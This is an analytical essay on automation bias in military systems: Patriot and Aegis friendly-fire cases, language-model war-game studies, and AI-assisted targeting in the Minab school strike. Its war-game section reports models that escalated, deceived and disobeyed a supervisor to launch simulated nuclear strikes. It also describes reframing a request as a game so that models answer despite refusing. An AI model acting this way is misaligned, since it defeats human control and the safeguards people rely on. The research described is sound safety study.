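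Taking the decision to fire away from the batteries also weakened missile defence. After the second shootdown, the Air Force allowed Patriot units to fire only with its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get authorisation, so the order largely ended Patriot's role in the war. Luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot had to stop.

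### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

Even very good software would have had trouble, because there were far more friendly flights than enemy missiles. According to the Defense Science Board, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles, a ratio it put at 4,000 to 1.

Suppose that the software recognises every enemy missile and mistakes a friendly flight for a missile with probability f. Over the whole campaign it raises 9 true alarms and 41,000 × f false ones. The chance that a given alarm is real is then

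9 / (9 + 41,000 × f)

| Friendly flights mistaken for missiles | False alarms | True alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 410 | 9 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 9 | 18% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 4 | 9 | 69% |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 0.4 | 9 | 96% |

Software that correctly identified 99.9 percent of friendly flights would give more than four false alarms for every true one. False alarms outnumber true ones unless the error rate is below about 1 in 4,600. In the war, Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft out of 41,000 flights. Those two were among 11 engagements, so nearly one in five was against the coalition's own side.

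The calculation treats each flight as one chance of a mistake. But several of the roughly 60 batteries in the field could see the same aircraft, and the Board estimated that there were millions of possible observations. The required error rate per observation is therefore even lower. Even the rate per flight would be hard to demonstrate. By the 3/n rule from the discussion of missile-defence testing, showing that fewer than 1 in 41,000 friendly flights cause a false alarm would take about 123,000 realistic test flights with no false alarms, three times as many flights as the coalition flew in the war.

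The same software's alarms would be much more reliable in the war that Patriot's operating rules assumed. With 1,000 enemy missiles and 1,000 friendly flights, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would give one false alarm and 1,000 true ones, so a crew that trusted the system would nearly always be right.

Planners knew before the invasion that the coalition would fly many aircraft and that Iraq had few missiles. They could have concluded from this, without seeing the source code, that most alarms could be false unless the software was extraordinarily accurate. But they could not have worked out from these facts alone how accurate the software was or what would fix the problem.

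A second check can greatly reduce false alarms if it is independent of the first. If it catches nine out of ten, the 41 in the table's second row fall to about four. IFF was supposed to provide such a check, but Patriot's software already counted a missing IFF reply as one of the signs of a missile. A broken transponder therefore helped to produce the wrong label and removed the evidence that could have corrected it.

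### Experiments on trust in automated advice

The Patriot crews' trust in the system is an example of automation bias, but accident reports cannot show how common this bias is, because nobody investigates the cases in which trusting the machine was right. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested for this bias by asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After giving a first answer, some participants received advice supposedly from a human analyst or an AI system, and they could then change their answer.

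People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. Trust also depended on the difficulty of the task, people's confidence in themselves and whether the adviser was described as highly trained.

This fits Hawley's complaint that the Army taught crews enough to operate the system but too little to question it. The evidence is indirect, though, because the participants were members of the public who faced no incoming missile and had no aircrew at risk. Horowitz and Kahn also measured people's existing knowledge of AI rather than assigning them to training, so those who knew more may have differed in other ways. The data predate the present wide use of language models, which may have changed how much people trust AI.

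Experience may protect professionals against some errors in using automation and encourage others. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, a philosophical paper that reviews some studies of professionals, describes research in which less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow an AI system's reading of a mammogram. But in a 1998 study of pilots by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, the experienced pilots were more likely to miss a problem that the automation had failed to flag. Hawley asks specifically for practice on hard cases in which the system is wrong.

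### Aegis and the Vincennes

The US Navy's Aegis system does a similar job on ships and also has an automatic mode. Both services have this mode because a salvo of missiles can arrive faster than people can respond, according to Armed Forces Journal's *Appropriate autonomy*. In *Army of None*, Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who worked on policy for autonomous weapons, describes how Aegis crews set rules in advance for which kinds of track the system may engage and how much human approval each needs. They treat the automation as a way of carrying out the captain's intentions, and they train intensively to understand what it will do. Scharre contrasts this with the Patriot crews of 2003, who were formally in charge but in effect relied on the machine instead of their own judgement.

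*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, draws a similar lesson from Patriot and Aegis. Armed forces can use similar technology very differently, and their choices about training, doctrine and certification can create or reduce automation bias. If so, an outsider who knew only the two systems' technical features could misjudge how dangerous each was.

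The comparison with Aegis has a weakness. Aegis crews rarely had to fire at anything in the air between the late 1980s and the recent fighting in the Red Sea, so they had few chances to shoot down the wrong aircraft, however good or bad they were. Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in a campaign with 41,000 friendly flights.

Aegis had also been involved in a much deadlier mistake on 3 July 1988, when the cruiser USS Vincennes, while fighting Iranian gunboats, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter, and the captain authorised the shot himself. Crewmen had told him that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although Aegis had correctly recorded that it was climbing.

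The Vincennes crew's error was nearly the opposite of automation bias, because they overlooked correct data from a machine, whereas the Patriot crews believed a machine that was wrong. Telling crews to trust automation less would not have saved the airliner, and neither would more human control, because people were already making the decisions. The case shows that human decision-makers on a ship with Aegis can still make this kind of mistake. It does not refute Scharre's point about organisations, because the Navy studied decision-making under stress after the disaster, and the crews he describes trained decades later.

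The Navy's investigation concluded that Aegis had worked as designed. *Machine Failing* argues that this standard is too narrow, because software can meet all its requirements and still fail the people who use it. On the Vincennes, operators had to compare successive altitude readings to tell whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. A display that showed the direction plainly might have prevented the misreading, so the design was partly responsible even though the recorded data were correct.

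### The Gettysburg in the Red Sea

Aegis crews faced many more targets during the fighting in the Red Sea. Early on 22 December 2024, local time, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at American F/A-18s that were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. The crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni rebel movement. The two airmen in the first jet saw the missile turn towards them and ejected before it hit. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind its target.

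The Navy published its investigation a year later. Its press summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the shootdown to organisational causes: too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" (people speaking up when something looks wrong) on the cruiser, and poor cohesion across the group.

The investigation also recorded many technical faults, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The ship had had intermittent failures for weeks in its IFF equipment and in Link 16, the data link that ships and aircraft use to share their positions. A radar aircraft overhead had trouble with its radar. The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing. A Navy official said that the problem with how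 Aegis handled IFF affected other ships too. Another said that the Navy had since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies.

Neither set of causes was enough on its own. Nobody had properly reported the IFF system's faults, so the sailors on watch did not know it was not working. Had they known, they could have treated a missing IFF reply as meaningless. Seck reports in *Five minutes of chaos* that they believed all friendly aircraft had already landed and had tagged the two jets as "unknown". The Gettysburg had also spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group and had taken no part in planning that day's strikes on Yemen.

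Investigators held the captain chiefly responsible and found that his decision was wrong given everything he could have known. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reported that they also faulted the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. Hawley wrote much the same about the Patriot crews, and the finding counts against treating the Navy's training as a lasting protection. Aegis training had not changed in principle since Scharre praised it, but this crew had little chance to practise with the aircraft it was supposed to protect.

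Seck writes that the officer responsible for the battle watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement.

### Shootdowns in the war with Iran

Investigators have published much less about the 2026 war between the United States and Iran. On the morning of 2 March, local time, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait, and all six airmen survived. U.S. Central Command said in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake during an Iranian attack with aircraft, missiles and drones.

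People familiar with the matter told Air & Space Forces Magazine that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was probably responsible for shooting down the three US F-15Es (*Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*). TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that a single jet fired three missiles while Iranian drones were crossing into Kuwait. If so, a pilot chose the targets, and the incident is weak evidence about automatic modes in ground-based systems, although the term "air defences" and the loss of three aircraft at once might suggest an automated missile battery that kept firing.

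In June, Iranian pilots said on state television that their raid on an American camp in Kuwait had caused the confusion (Binnie, 2026, *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns*). They had an obvious interest in claiming this, but their account is compatible with Central Command's mention of Iranian aircraft.

An American F-16 pilot ejected over the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* (Slayton, 2026) reports that Central Command's preliminary assessment is that the cause was "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". A full investigation has begun, and it is unclear whether anything hit the jet. Outsiders cannot tell whether this was another case of misplaced trust in equipment until investigators establish what the other crew saw and whether the F-16's identification signal reached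 them.

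## Language models in simulated international crises

Researchers study how language models might advise military staff in a crisis by having the models play war games, because there is no public record of real cases comparable to that of the Patriot and Aegis shootdowns. The results range from nuclear strikes in nearly every game to nuclear use in fewer than 2 percent of answers.

### Eight countries played by one model

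*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports the first widely cited experiment of this kind. The researchers invented eight countries, loosely based on real ones, and had the same language model play all eight. In the prompt, the model's instructions, they described each country's history and goals and told the model that it made military and foreign-policy decisions. They did not mention that the events were simulated.

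Rivera and colleagues tested five models from three starting points (a calm situation, an invasion and a cyberattack) and ran each combination ten times, for 150 games in all. Each game lasted 14 turns, and each turn represented a day. On every turn, the model reasoned privately about a country's situation and then chose actions for it from a list of 27, which ranged from trade negotiations to a nuclear attack. A separate model summarised the consequences, and the summary became part of the next day's prompt.

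To measure escalation, the researchers sorted the actions into six grades of severity and gave grade x a score of 2^x − 4. The scores are −2 for de-escalation, 0 for actions that keep the status quo, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for a nuclear attack. A country's daily score is the sum of its actions' scores.

All five models escalated at the start, and none showed statistically significant de-escalation over the two weeks. They also tended to build up their armed forces, even in games that began calmly. Some scores jumped by more than half in a single turn, and the researchers found no reliable pattern that would have predicted the jumps. The games with a calm start went as follows:

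| Model | Violent actions, non-nuclear | Nuclear actions | Average escalation score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 9.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.0% | 0.2% | 20.9 |
| Claude 2.0 | 0.03% | 0% | 4.8 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 2.6% | 0.2% | 4.4 |
| GPT-4-Base | 5.7% | 7.1% | 19.1 |

The average score is a poor guide to danger. GPT-4's was more than twice Llama-2-Chat's, although GPT-4 never used violence in these games and Llama-2-Chat occasionally launched nuclear weapons. This was mainly because GPT-4 took about three times as many actions, including a lot of posturing that added to its score. The small percentages can also mislead, since GPT-3.5's 0.2 percent came to more than one nuclear action per game.

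GPT-4-Base was the most violent model because it lacked the training that companies use to make models follow instructions and avoid harm. It once justified a simulated nuclear attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it." Rivera and colleagues say that GPT-4-Base does not represent the models companies release. They call the study a proof of concept and expect that the details of their prompts affected the results.

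### The same crisis with human experts

Rivera and colleagues had no human players, so their scores do not show whether people would have escalated less. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared people with language models. They divided 214 people with backgrounds in the armed forces, intelligence, government or research into 48 teams, which advised an American president during a confrontation with Chinese vessels near the Taiwan Strait. The teams first recommended rules of engagement for a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second move, they planned a response after the weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties.

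GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated whole teams in the same game, with 80 games for each configuration. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. All three models chose to hold fire unless fired upon more often than the experts did, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o also let the AI weapon handle targeting more often.

The study's results were mixed, although other researchers have since cited it as showing that models are significantly more aggressive than experts. The models' aggressiveness depended on how much simulated discussion among team members they had to write before deciding. Writing a discussion first made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more aggressive, which brought them closer to the human teams. GPT-4o tended to become more aggressive than the humans as the discussion grew longer.

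The simulated advisers hardly ever disagreed. Lamparth and colleagues described every member of a team as a strict pacifist, and then as an "aggressive sociopath", and found no significant difference in the team's choices. This matters if a headquarters wants a model to stand in for a group of people with different views.

Instructions could also backfire. The president's priorities were, in order, to protect American lives, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalation. When the briefing included them, GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire at the Chinese vessels, perhaps because it gave most weight to the first two.

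### Agents that acted against orders

*Nuclear Deployed* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve newer models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and o1, as autonomous agents in simulations. The models took catastrophic actions and used deception without being told to. Better reasoning did not prevent this behaviour, and some models disobeyed a supervisor's orders and launched a nuclear strike.

Instructing the model is therefore a weak safeguard by itself. A real headquarters could add a stronger one by not connecting the model to any weapon.

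### Nuclear crises with newer models

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports 21 games, totalling 329 turns, between three much more capable models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Kenneth Payne, a strategist at King's College London, had the models lead two fictional nuclear powers based on the early Cold War. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

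At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when they were losing. GPT-5.2 played very differently when there was a deadline. Against the other models, it was cautious and lost all four games without a deadline, but it won six of the eight games with one. Its typical peak of escalation rose from nuclear posturing to threats of an all-out strike. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other differences between the scenarios may explain part of the change.

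The rules of the game probably explain part of the violence. Whichever side escalated further on a turn gained territory, so conceding meant losing ground, and a side with enough territory won. But the rules did not make nuclear war inevitable, since GPT-5.2 played 40 turns against a copy of itself without either side going beyond nuclear signalling. Payne also included random accidents that replaced a chosen action with a more severe one. These caused two of the three all-out nuclear attacks, and Gemini chose the third deliberately.

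*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) used a much simpler format. Researchers from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI wrote 151 scenarios, each a single multiple-choice question. They varied the wording and the country receiving the advice, and asked eight models every version five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 percent of answers, but nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent.

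Part of the gap between 95 percent and 2 percent comes from what the researchers counted. Payne counted games, and an average game had about 31 choices (nearly 16 turns with two players). If each choice had an independent 2 percent chance of being a nuclear strike, the share of games with at least one would be

1 − 0.98^31 ≈ 47%

So the difference in counting could account for about half of Payne's figure. The rest must come from other differences, such as the rules, scenarios and models. Both studies used GPT-5.2, so the age of the models cannot be the whole explanation.

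Jensen and colleagues also found that answers were unstable, with all five runs agreeing on only 43 percent of the escalation questions. On 24 percent, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. This difference may reflect the countries' different nuclear doctrines rather than bias.

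### From a simulation to a headquarters

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* cites the experiments by Rivera's and Xu's teams as evidence of escalation risks in military AI. It predicts that armed forces will add frontier models to their existing tools and inherit the models' weaknesses. Armed forces have begun to use such models, and Claude reportedly ran inside the US military's Maven Smart System. But the inference holds only if the models behave much as they did in the experiments once an organisation has built a system around them, and the experiments leave out at least five things that could change the outcome.

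A careful prompt would probably lower the risk of escalation. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated the calm version of Rivera's game with a small model, Mistral-7B. When they told it to think about de-escalation before acting, its average escalation score fell by 57 percent. Lowering its temperature, which controls how random the output is, cut the score by up to 48 percent.

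Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, but their evidence is too thin to support this. They tested one model, with ten games per setting, and did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals. No nuclear attacks occurred in the ten games with the de-escalation prompt, but that result is still compatible with a 26 percent chance of an attack in the next game. A user can also make a model more aggressive by adding a sentence to the prompt.

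The wording of a question can also remove a safeguard. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found that several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine models took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. Some of them recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. An officer who asked a commercial model directly might get a refusal, but a military customer might have the refusals removed. Giving models tools would probably raise the risk, because a model that can send messages or assign missions can do harm before anyone reads its reasoning.

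A headquarters would give the model intelligence reports, war plans and rules of engagement. Accurate documents should reduce mistakes about the facts, and models do use what they know about a country's policies. In a quarter of the answers about China that Jensen and colleagues reviewed, the model mentioned the country's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. But in a crisis the documents would probably raise the risk, because enemies try to plant false information and military plans contain mostly military options. Background reading on restraint may not offset this. Elbaum and Panter added a 50-word summary of research on escalation to their prompt, and the average score fell by only 8 percent.

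In the games by Rivera's team and by Payne, the model's choice took effect without anyone reading it. An experienced person reading the advice would probably lower the risk by rejecting bad recommendations, especially ones as strange as GPT-4-Base's. Plausible recommendations are harder to reject, and in the earlier experiment on identifying aircraft, people with a little knowledge of AI were the most prone to automation bias. Someone who asks the model only once also cannot see that it would have answered differently the next time. Asking five times takes little effort and would reveal much of this instability.

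The risk depends partly on the authority of the person reading the model's output. Most people in a headquarters cannot order an attack, so the risk is lower than in simulations where the model acts as head of state. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have also said that humans will keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, although a model could still influence which options those humans consider. The risk is greater where one reader can act alone, so a ship's captain who may open fire in self-defence is a more worrying user than an analyst writing a memo about nuclear strategy.

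**Review before action.** Reviewing orders before anyone acts on them would probably lower the risk, because a second person can stop a bad order that the first reader accepted, but this requires time. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, so an hour-long review would not have helped them. Payne's results suggest that a deadline could also make the model's advice more extreme when people have the least time to check it.

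The simulations probably overstate the danger of using language models for slow staff work. They may understate it for a fast crisis in which a model can use tools, is working from misleading documents, and reports to someone who can act without anyone else's approval. In both cases, the percentages from these games do not give the chance that a real headquarters will escalate.

### What the experiments can still show

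Supporters of such tests can reply that a model's tendencies are worth knowing before deployment. This is a good reply, particularly when a test contradicts a general claim of safety, because one bad result can refute such a claim even if it does not show how often the problem would occur in service. GPT-5.2, for example, looked restrained in Payne's open-ended games, and a tester who had run only those might have approved it. The games with deadlines showed that its restraint depended on the situation.

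Small changes in the set-up can have large effects, and this is probably the finding that applies most widely. Researchers have found it with different models, rules and scoring methods, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of one game. A buyer therefore has good reason to distrust a test of the model alone, even if the result is reassuring.

Secrecy strengthens the case for these experiments, because simulations are nearly the only public evidence on how language models would advise a government in a crisis. That scarcity does not make the simulations more accurate, so there is also reason to demand tests of the real systems, and perhaps to delay the most dangerous uses until someone has done them.

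Jensen, Atalan and Reynolds (2024), in *Large Language Models Are What We Make of Them*, object that the debate treats models in isolation. They argue that no technology poses a risk independently of the people and institutions around it, and that researchers should study the bureaucracy as closely as the model. The experiments partly support them, since prompts, temperature settings and deadlines seem to have changed what the models did. Two of their reassuring claims are weaker. They wrote that a model told to de-escalate will look for ways to do so, but GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire when its instructions included avoiding escalation. They also wrote that these models cannot reason strategically, which is no longer true. The models in Payne's games predicted their opponents' moves and built reputations that they later exploited.

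All three also worked on the 2026 benchmark, which leaves out the organisation too. The researchers acknowledge this and say that any system with its own prompts, documents and tools needs separate testing. Scale AI has a commercial interest in the subject because it has worked on decision systems for the US government. However, the researchers released their scenarios and the models' answers, so others can check the results.

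### Testing a real headquarters

A useful study would test the system as installed, with the same model version, prompt, documents and tools, and repeat the tests after every significant update. The officers who use the system would take part, working under realistic time limits. Some teams would get the model's advice, some would get the same advice labelled as a human analyst's, and some would get none. Researchers would need these comparisons to tell whether the model had made the officers more aggressive or whether they would have accepted the same advice from anyone. The study would mainly measure which orders the headquarters approved, since a dangerous recommendation that everyone rejects does little harm.

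Such exercises are expensive, and dangerous recommendations may be rare. Researchers could reduce the cost by measuring two things separately:

chance of a dangerous order = chance that the model recommends it × chance that the staff approve it once recommended

Testers could estimate how often a model gives dangerous advice by running it thousands of times without any officers. To estimate how often staff would approve such advice, they could plant it in exercises and count the approvals. Suppose that the model gives dangerous advice in 2 percent of simulated crises and that the staff reject it in all of 30 exercises. By the 3/n rule, the staff probably approve it less than 10 percent of the time, so the combined risk is below about 0.2 percent, or 1 in 500. Showing this with ordinary exercises would take about 1,500 without a dangerous order.

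The shortcut works only if the planted advice is as persuasive as the model's own mistakes and the simulated crises resemble real ones. It also leaves out orders the staff would have given without the model. A government could publish both rates without revealing its prompts or war plans, but an enemy would learn how easily the government's officers accept bad advice.

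## Target selection software in Gaza and the strike on the Minab school

Armed forces already use software that proposes targets, and outsiders have learned something about how staff work with it from the wars in Gaza and Iran. Most of the evidence comes from anonymous officials, because neither Israel nor the United States has published the records that would settle disputes about its use.

### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

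In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published *'Lavender'* in +972 Magazine, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. A check of several hundred names had suggested about 10 percent were wrong. Officers still spent as little as 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that it belonged to a man. Early in the war, they were allowed to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a junior militant, and more than 100 in a strike on a senior commander. Another system, Gospel, recommends buildings as targets.

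The Israel Defense Forces denied much of this. They said they use no AI system to identify militants, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts examine every target independently. They also said they assess expected civilian harm separately for each strike. However, The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order from the first day of the war let officers risk up to 20 civilians per strike, so a second investigation supports that figure. The error rate and the 20-second figure come from Abraham's sources.

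A short calculation shows how much depends on such orders. Suppose that a share e of strikes are aimed at someone who is not a militant, and that each strike kills b bystanders on average. Then

expected civilian deaths per strike = e + b

The reported limits were ceilings, not averages, so the table assumes at most five bystanders per strike.

| Strikes on the wrong person | Bystanders killed per strike | Civilian deaths in 1,000 strikes |
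| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 5 | 5,100 |
| 0% | 5 | 5,000 |
| 10% | 1 | 1,100 |
| 10% | 0 | 100 |

Eliminating the program's errors would save 100 lives in 1,000 strikes. Reducing bystander deaths from five to one per strike, for instance by not bombing people in their homes, would save 4,000. This holds whether Lavender is an AI system or, as the army says, a database. The program's accuracy becomes the main concern only when commanders allow almost no bystander deaths.

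The threshold that commanders set also affects the error rate. Suppose a strict threshold gives 10,000 names, of which 2 percent are wrong, and a looser one gives 37,000, of which 10 percent are wrong. Loosening the threshold then raises the number of wrong names from 200 to 3,700 with the same model.

How long officers spend reviewing each name is also a choice. Reviewing 37,000 names takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each. At half an hour each, it takes 18,500 hours, which 100 officers working ten hours a day could finish in under three weeks. The length of the list therefore did not make a careful review impossible, though an army in a hurry may not want to spare 100 officers.

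### The strike on the school

On the morning of 28 February 2026, in the first hours of the US-Israeli war against Iran, an American missile strike destroyed much of the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. The building had once belonged to a neighbouring Revolutionary Guards naval base, which American forces were attacking that morning. The New York Times (2026) established from satellite images that a fence had separated the school from the base since some time between 2013 and 2016. The images also showed new public entrances, a sports field painted on asphalt, and blue and pink walls. The school was also easy to find online, according to Aaj News' *Bombed Iranian girls school had vivid website and years-long online presence*.

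Counts of the dead from the Minab school strike differ. *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data* (Ali and Stewart, 2026) quotes a count from Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva. *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence* (Cohen) gives a later count from Iranian state media. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports the counts of a local prosecutor and of independent investigators.

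| Who gave the count | Children | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Iran's ambassador, March | 150 | not given |
| Iranian officials, March | most of the dead | at least 175 |
| Iranian state media, cited in July | 168 | 182 |
| Minab's prosecutor, cited in September | 120 | 156 |
| Independent investigators, September | 123 | 157 |

The lowest two totals are probably the most reliable. They nearly agree, the prosecutor broke the dead down by group, and an Iranian official had no obvious reason to understate the number. American senators mixed the figures in a letter of 13 July, published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), citing at least 175 dead, about 120 of them children. They wrote that this toll would make the strike the US military's largest civilian casualty incident since 1991.

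### Maven, Claude and the route to a strike order

The US military planned its strikes with the Maven Smart System. Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon project that used computer vision to search drone footage for militants' hideouts. Google withdrew from the project in 2018 under pressure from employees, and Palantir took over. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes the present version as a decision-support system that combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, and intercepted communications in one picture. It can list targets by type, rank them, and suggest which unit should attack and with which munitions. After a strike, it can use damage reports to draw up a new target list within minutes.

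The Pentagon added Anthropic's language model Claude to Maven in late 2024, and accounts of Claude's role differ. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, writes that it scans and summarises documents. According to The New York Times, it does not directly create targets but helps to identify points of interest. The Decoder reported in *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. That report probably attributes to Claude what Maven as a whole did, a confusion that Defense One (2026) had warned about in March.

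A target such as the Minab base starts as a database record. *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a Washington Post story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, describes the process. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps a database of thousands of possible targets. Each has a number and an agency responsible for updating its record. For Minab, that agency was probably either the DIA or the intelligence staff of Central Command, the headquarters running the war. Legal advisers review a proposed target, and a commander, usually a three-star officer, approves it. Officers at Central Command then produce the coordinates. If the DIA's data are old, intelligence officers are supposed to check them against newer satellite images.

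The missile does not repeat any of these checks. A Tomahawk flies to the coordinates it is given, so its precision does not help when the building there is mislabelled.

This process makes it hard to say whether AI "selected" the school. Suppose a planner asks Maven for Iranian naval facilities near the Strait of Hormuz, and Maven returns the Minab compound because analysts labelled it a naval facility years ago. It would be true both that AI recommended the site and that people had put it on the list. Klare writes that the school was added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, but also that AI's role in the strike is unclear.

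Maven's widely quoted accuracy figures have little bearing on the Minab strike. Air Force Times mentions the strike alongside Pentagon data from 2024, according to which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time and human analysts 84 percent. Those figures are old, and they measure how well software recognises things in images, whereas the error at Minab was already in the database record.

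### Blame and exoneration in March

Many people immediately suspected that AI had played a part in the strike. Central Command's chief, Admiral Brad Cooper, confirmed on 11 March that his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools", and the Pentagon was in a public dispute with Anthropic over limits on Claude's use. Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026) asked on 12 March whether the military had relied on AI to target the school, and more than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth with questions about AI. These questions were reasonable, but nobody had yet produced evidence linking the software to the strike on the school.

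On 11 March The New York Times reported that a military investigation had preliminarily found the United States responsible for the strike. The investigation had also found that officers at Central Command created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data that labelled the school a military target. Reuters confirmed the use of outdated data the same day through two sources. Investigators had looked at whether AI models or other data-processing programs had caused the error, and officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause. They also said they did not yet know why nobody had double-checked the data.

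A week later Albergotti reported in Semafor that humans, not AI, were to blame, citing former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. They said the compound would have been a "deliberate target", which analysts select long in advance, and that Maven's AI was mostly meant for unknown or moving targets. Albergotti added that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since an internet search or a close comparison of satellite images could have revealed the school.

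His account is good evidence that people wrote the original label, but much weaker evidence that AI played no part, because it mostly describes how such strikes usually work. His sources said that reviewers would have looked at the target again in the last day or two, but they did not know whether anyone had asked for the images to be compared. The Washington Post had also reported that Maven suggested and prioritised targets and supplied coordinates while officers planned this campaign. The investigators had not established why nobody checked, and the use of AI was most likely to matter to that question.

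Human Rights Watch (2026) was firmer on 12 March, saying that the findings showed a violation of the laws of war that was more than "a blameless mistake", because the military must take all feasible precautions to avoid harming civilians. It did not settle AI's role, but that duty applies however an error enters the target list.

### The analyst's note and the old database

The next explanation concerns a note from 2019, when an analyst recorded in a digital intelligence tool that the site in Minab was changing. According to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder, the tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. This explanation was public by 28 June, when ИноСМИ published *Обо всем знали* (2026), a Russian account of the American reporting.

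The official database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people typing in changes. An automated replacement called MARS is years behind schedule, and at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB. In the mid-2010s, some target data for Syria were 10 or 20 years old. Congress's audit office pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

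The satellite images used for Minab were reportedly seven years old, but their age does not fully explain the strike, because images from about 2019 should already have shown a school. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation that found painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings in an image from 2018. Newer images would therefore have helped only if someone had used them to check whether the label was still correct. Staff apparently had several chances to check. According to a letter published by Senator Kaine's office (2026), the school "continued to be revalidated" as a military target after the analyst raised concerns.

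Armies can make this mistake without AI. In 1999 the CIA used old maps to identify what it thought was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. The building was the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and an American air strike on it killed three people. Military planners had assumed that the CIA had verified the site. The CIA's director told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because the agency's workforce was "spread thin".

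A better language model probably would not have caught the error at Minab if it could read only the official database, because the analyst's note was somewhere else. A model that could also search the public internet might well have found the school's website. Albergotti is therefore right that AI could have prevented the strike, but only if someone had first given it access to the right information and told it to look for civilians.

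### Warnings and optional vetting

In July CNN reported that senior commanders had been told the data were old. According to CNN's account, as relayed in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts that outdated intelligence needed to be verified again. Three sources said that commanders bypassed these warnings for "expediency" as they rushed to supply targets for the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the strike.

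If CNN's sources are right, the commanders knew that records like this one might be wrong, even though they did not know that the building was a school. Before CNN's report, it had looked as though each officer lacked information and trusted a record that seemed sound.

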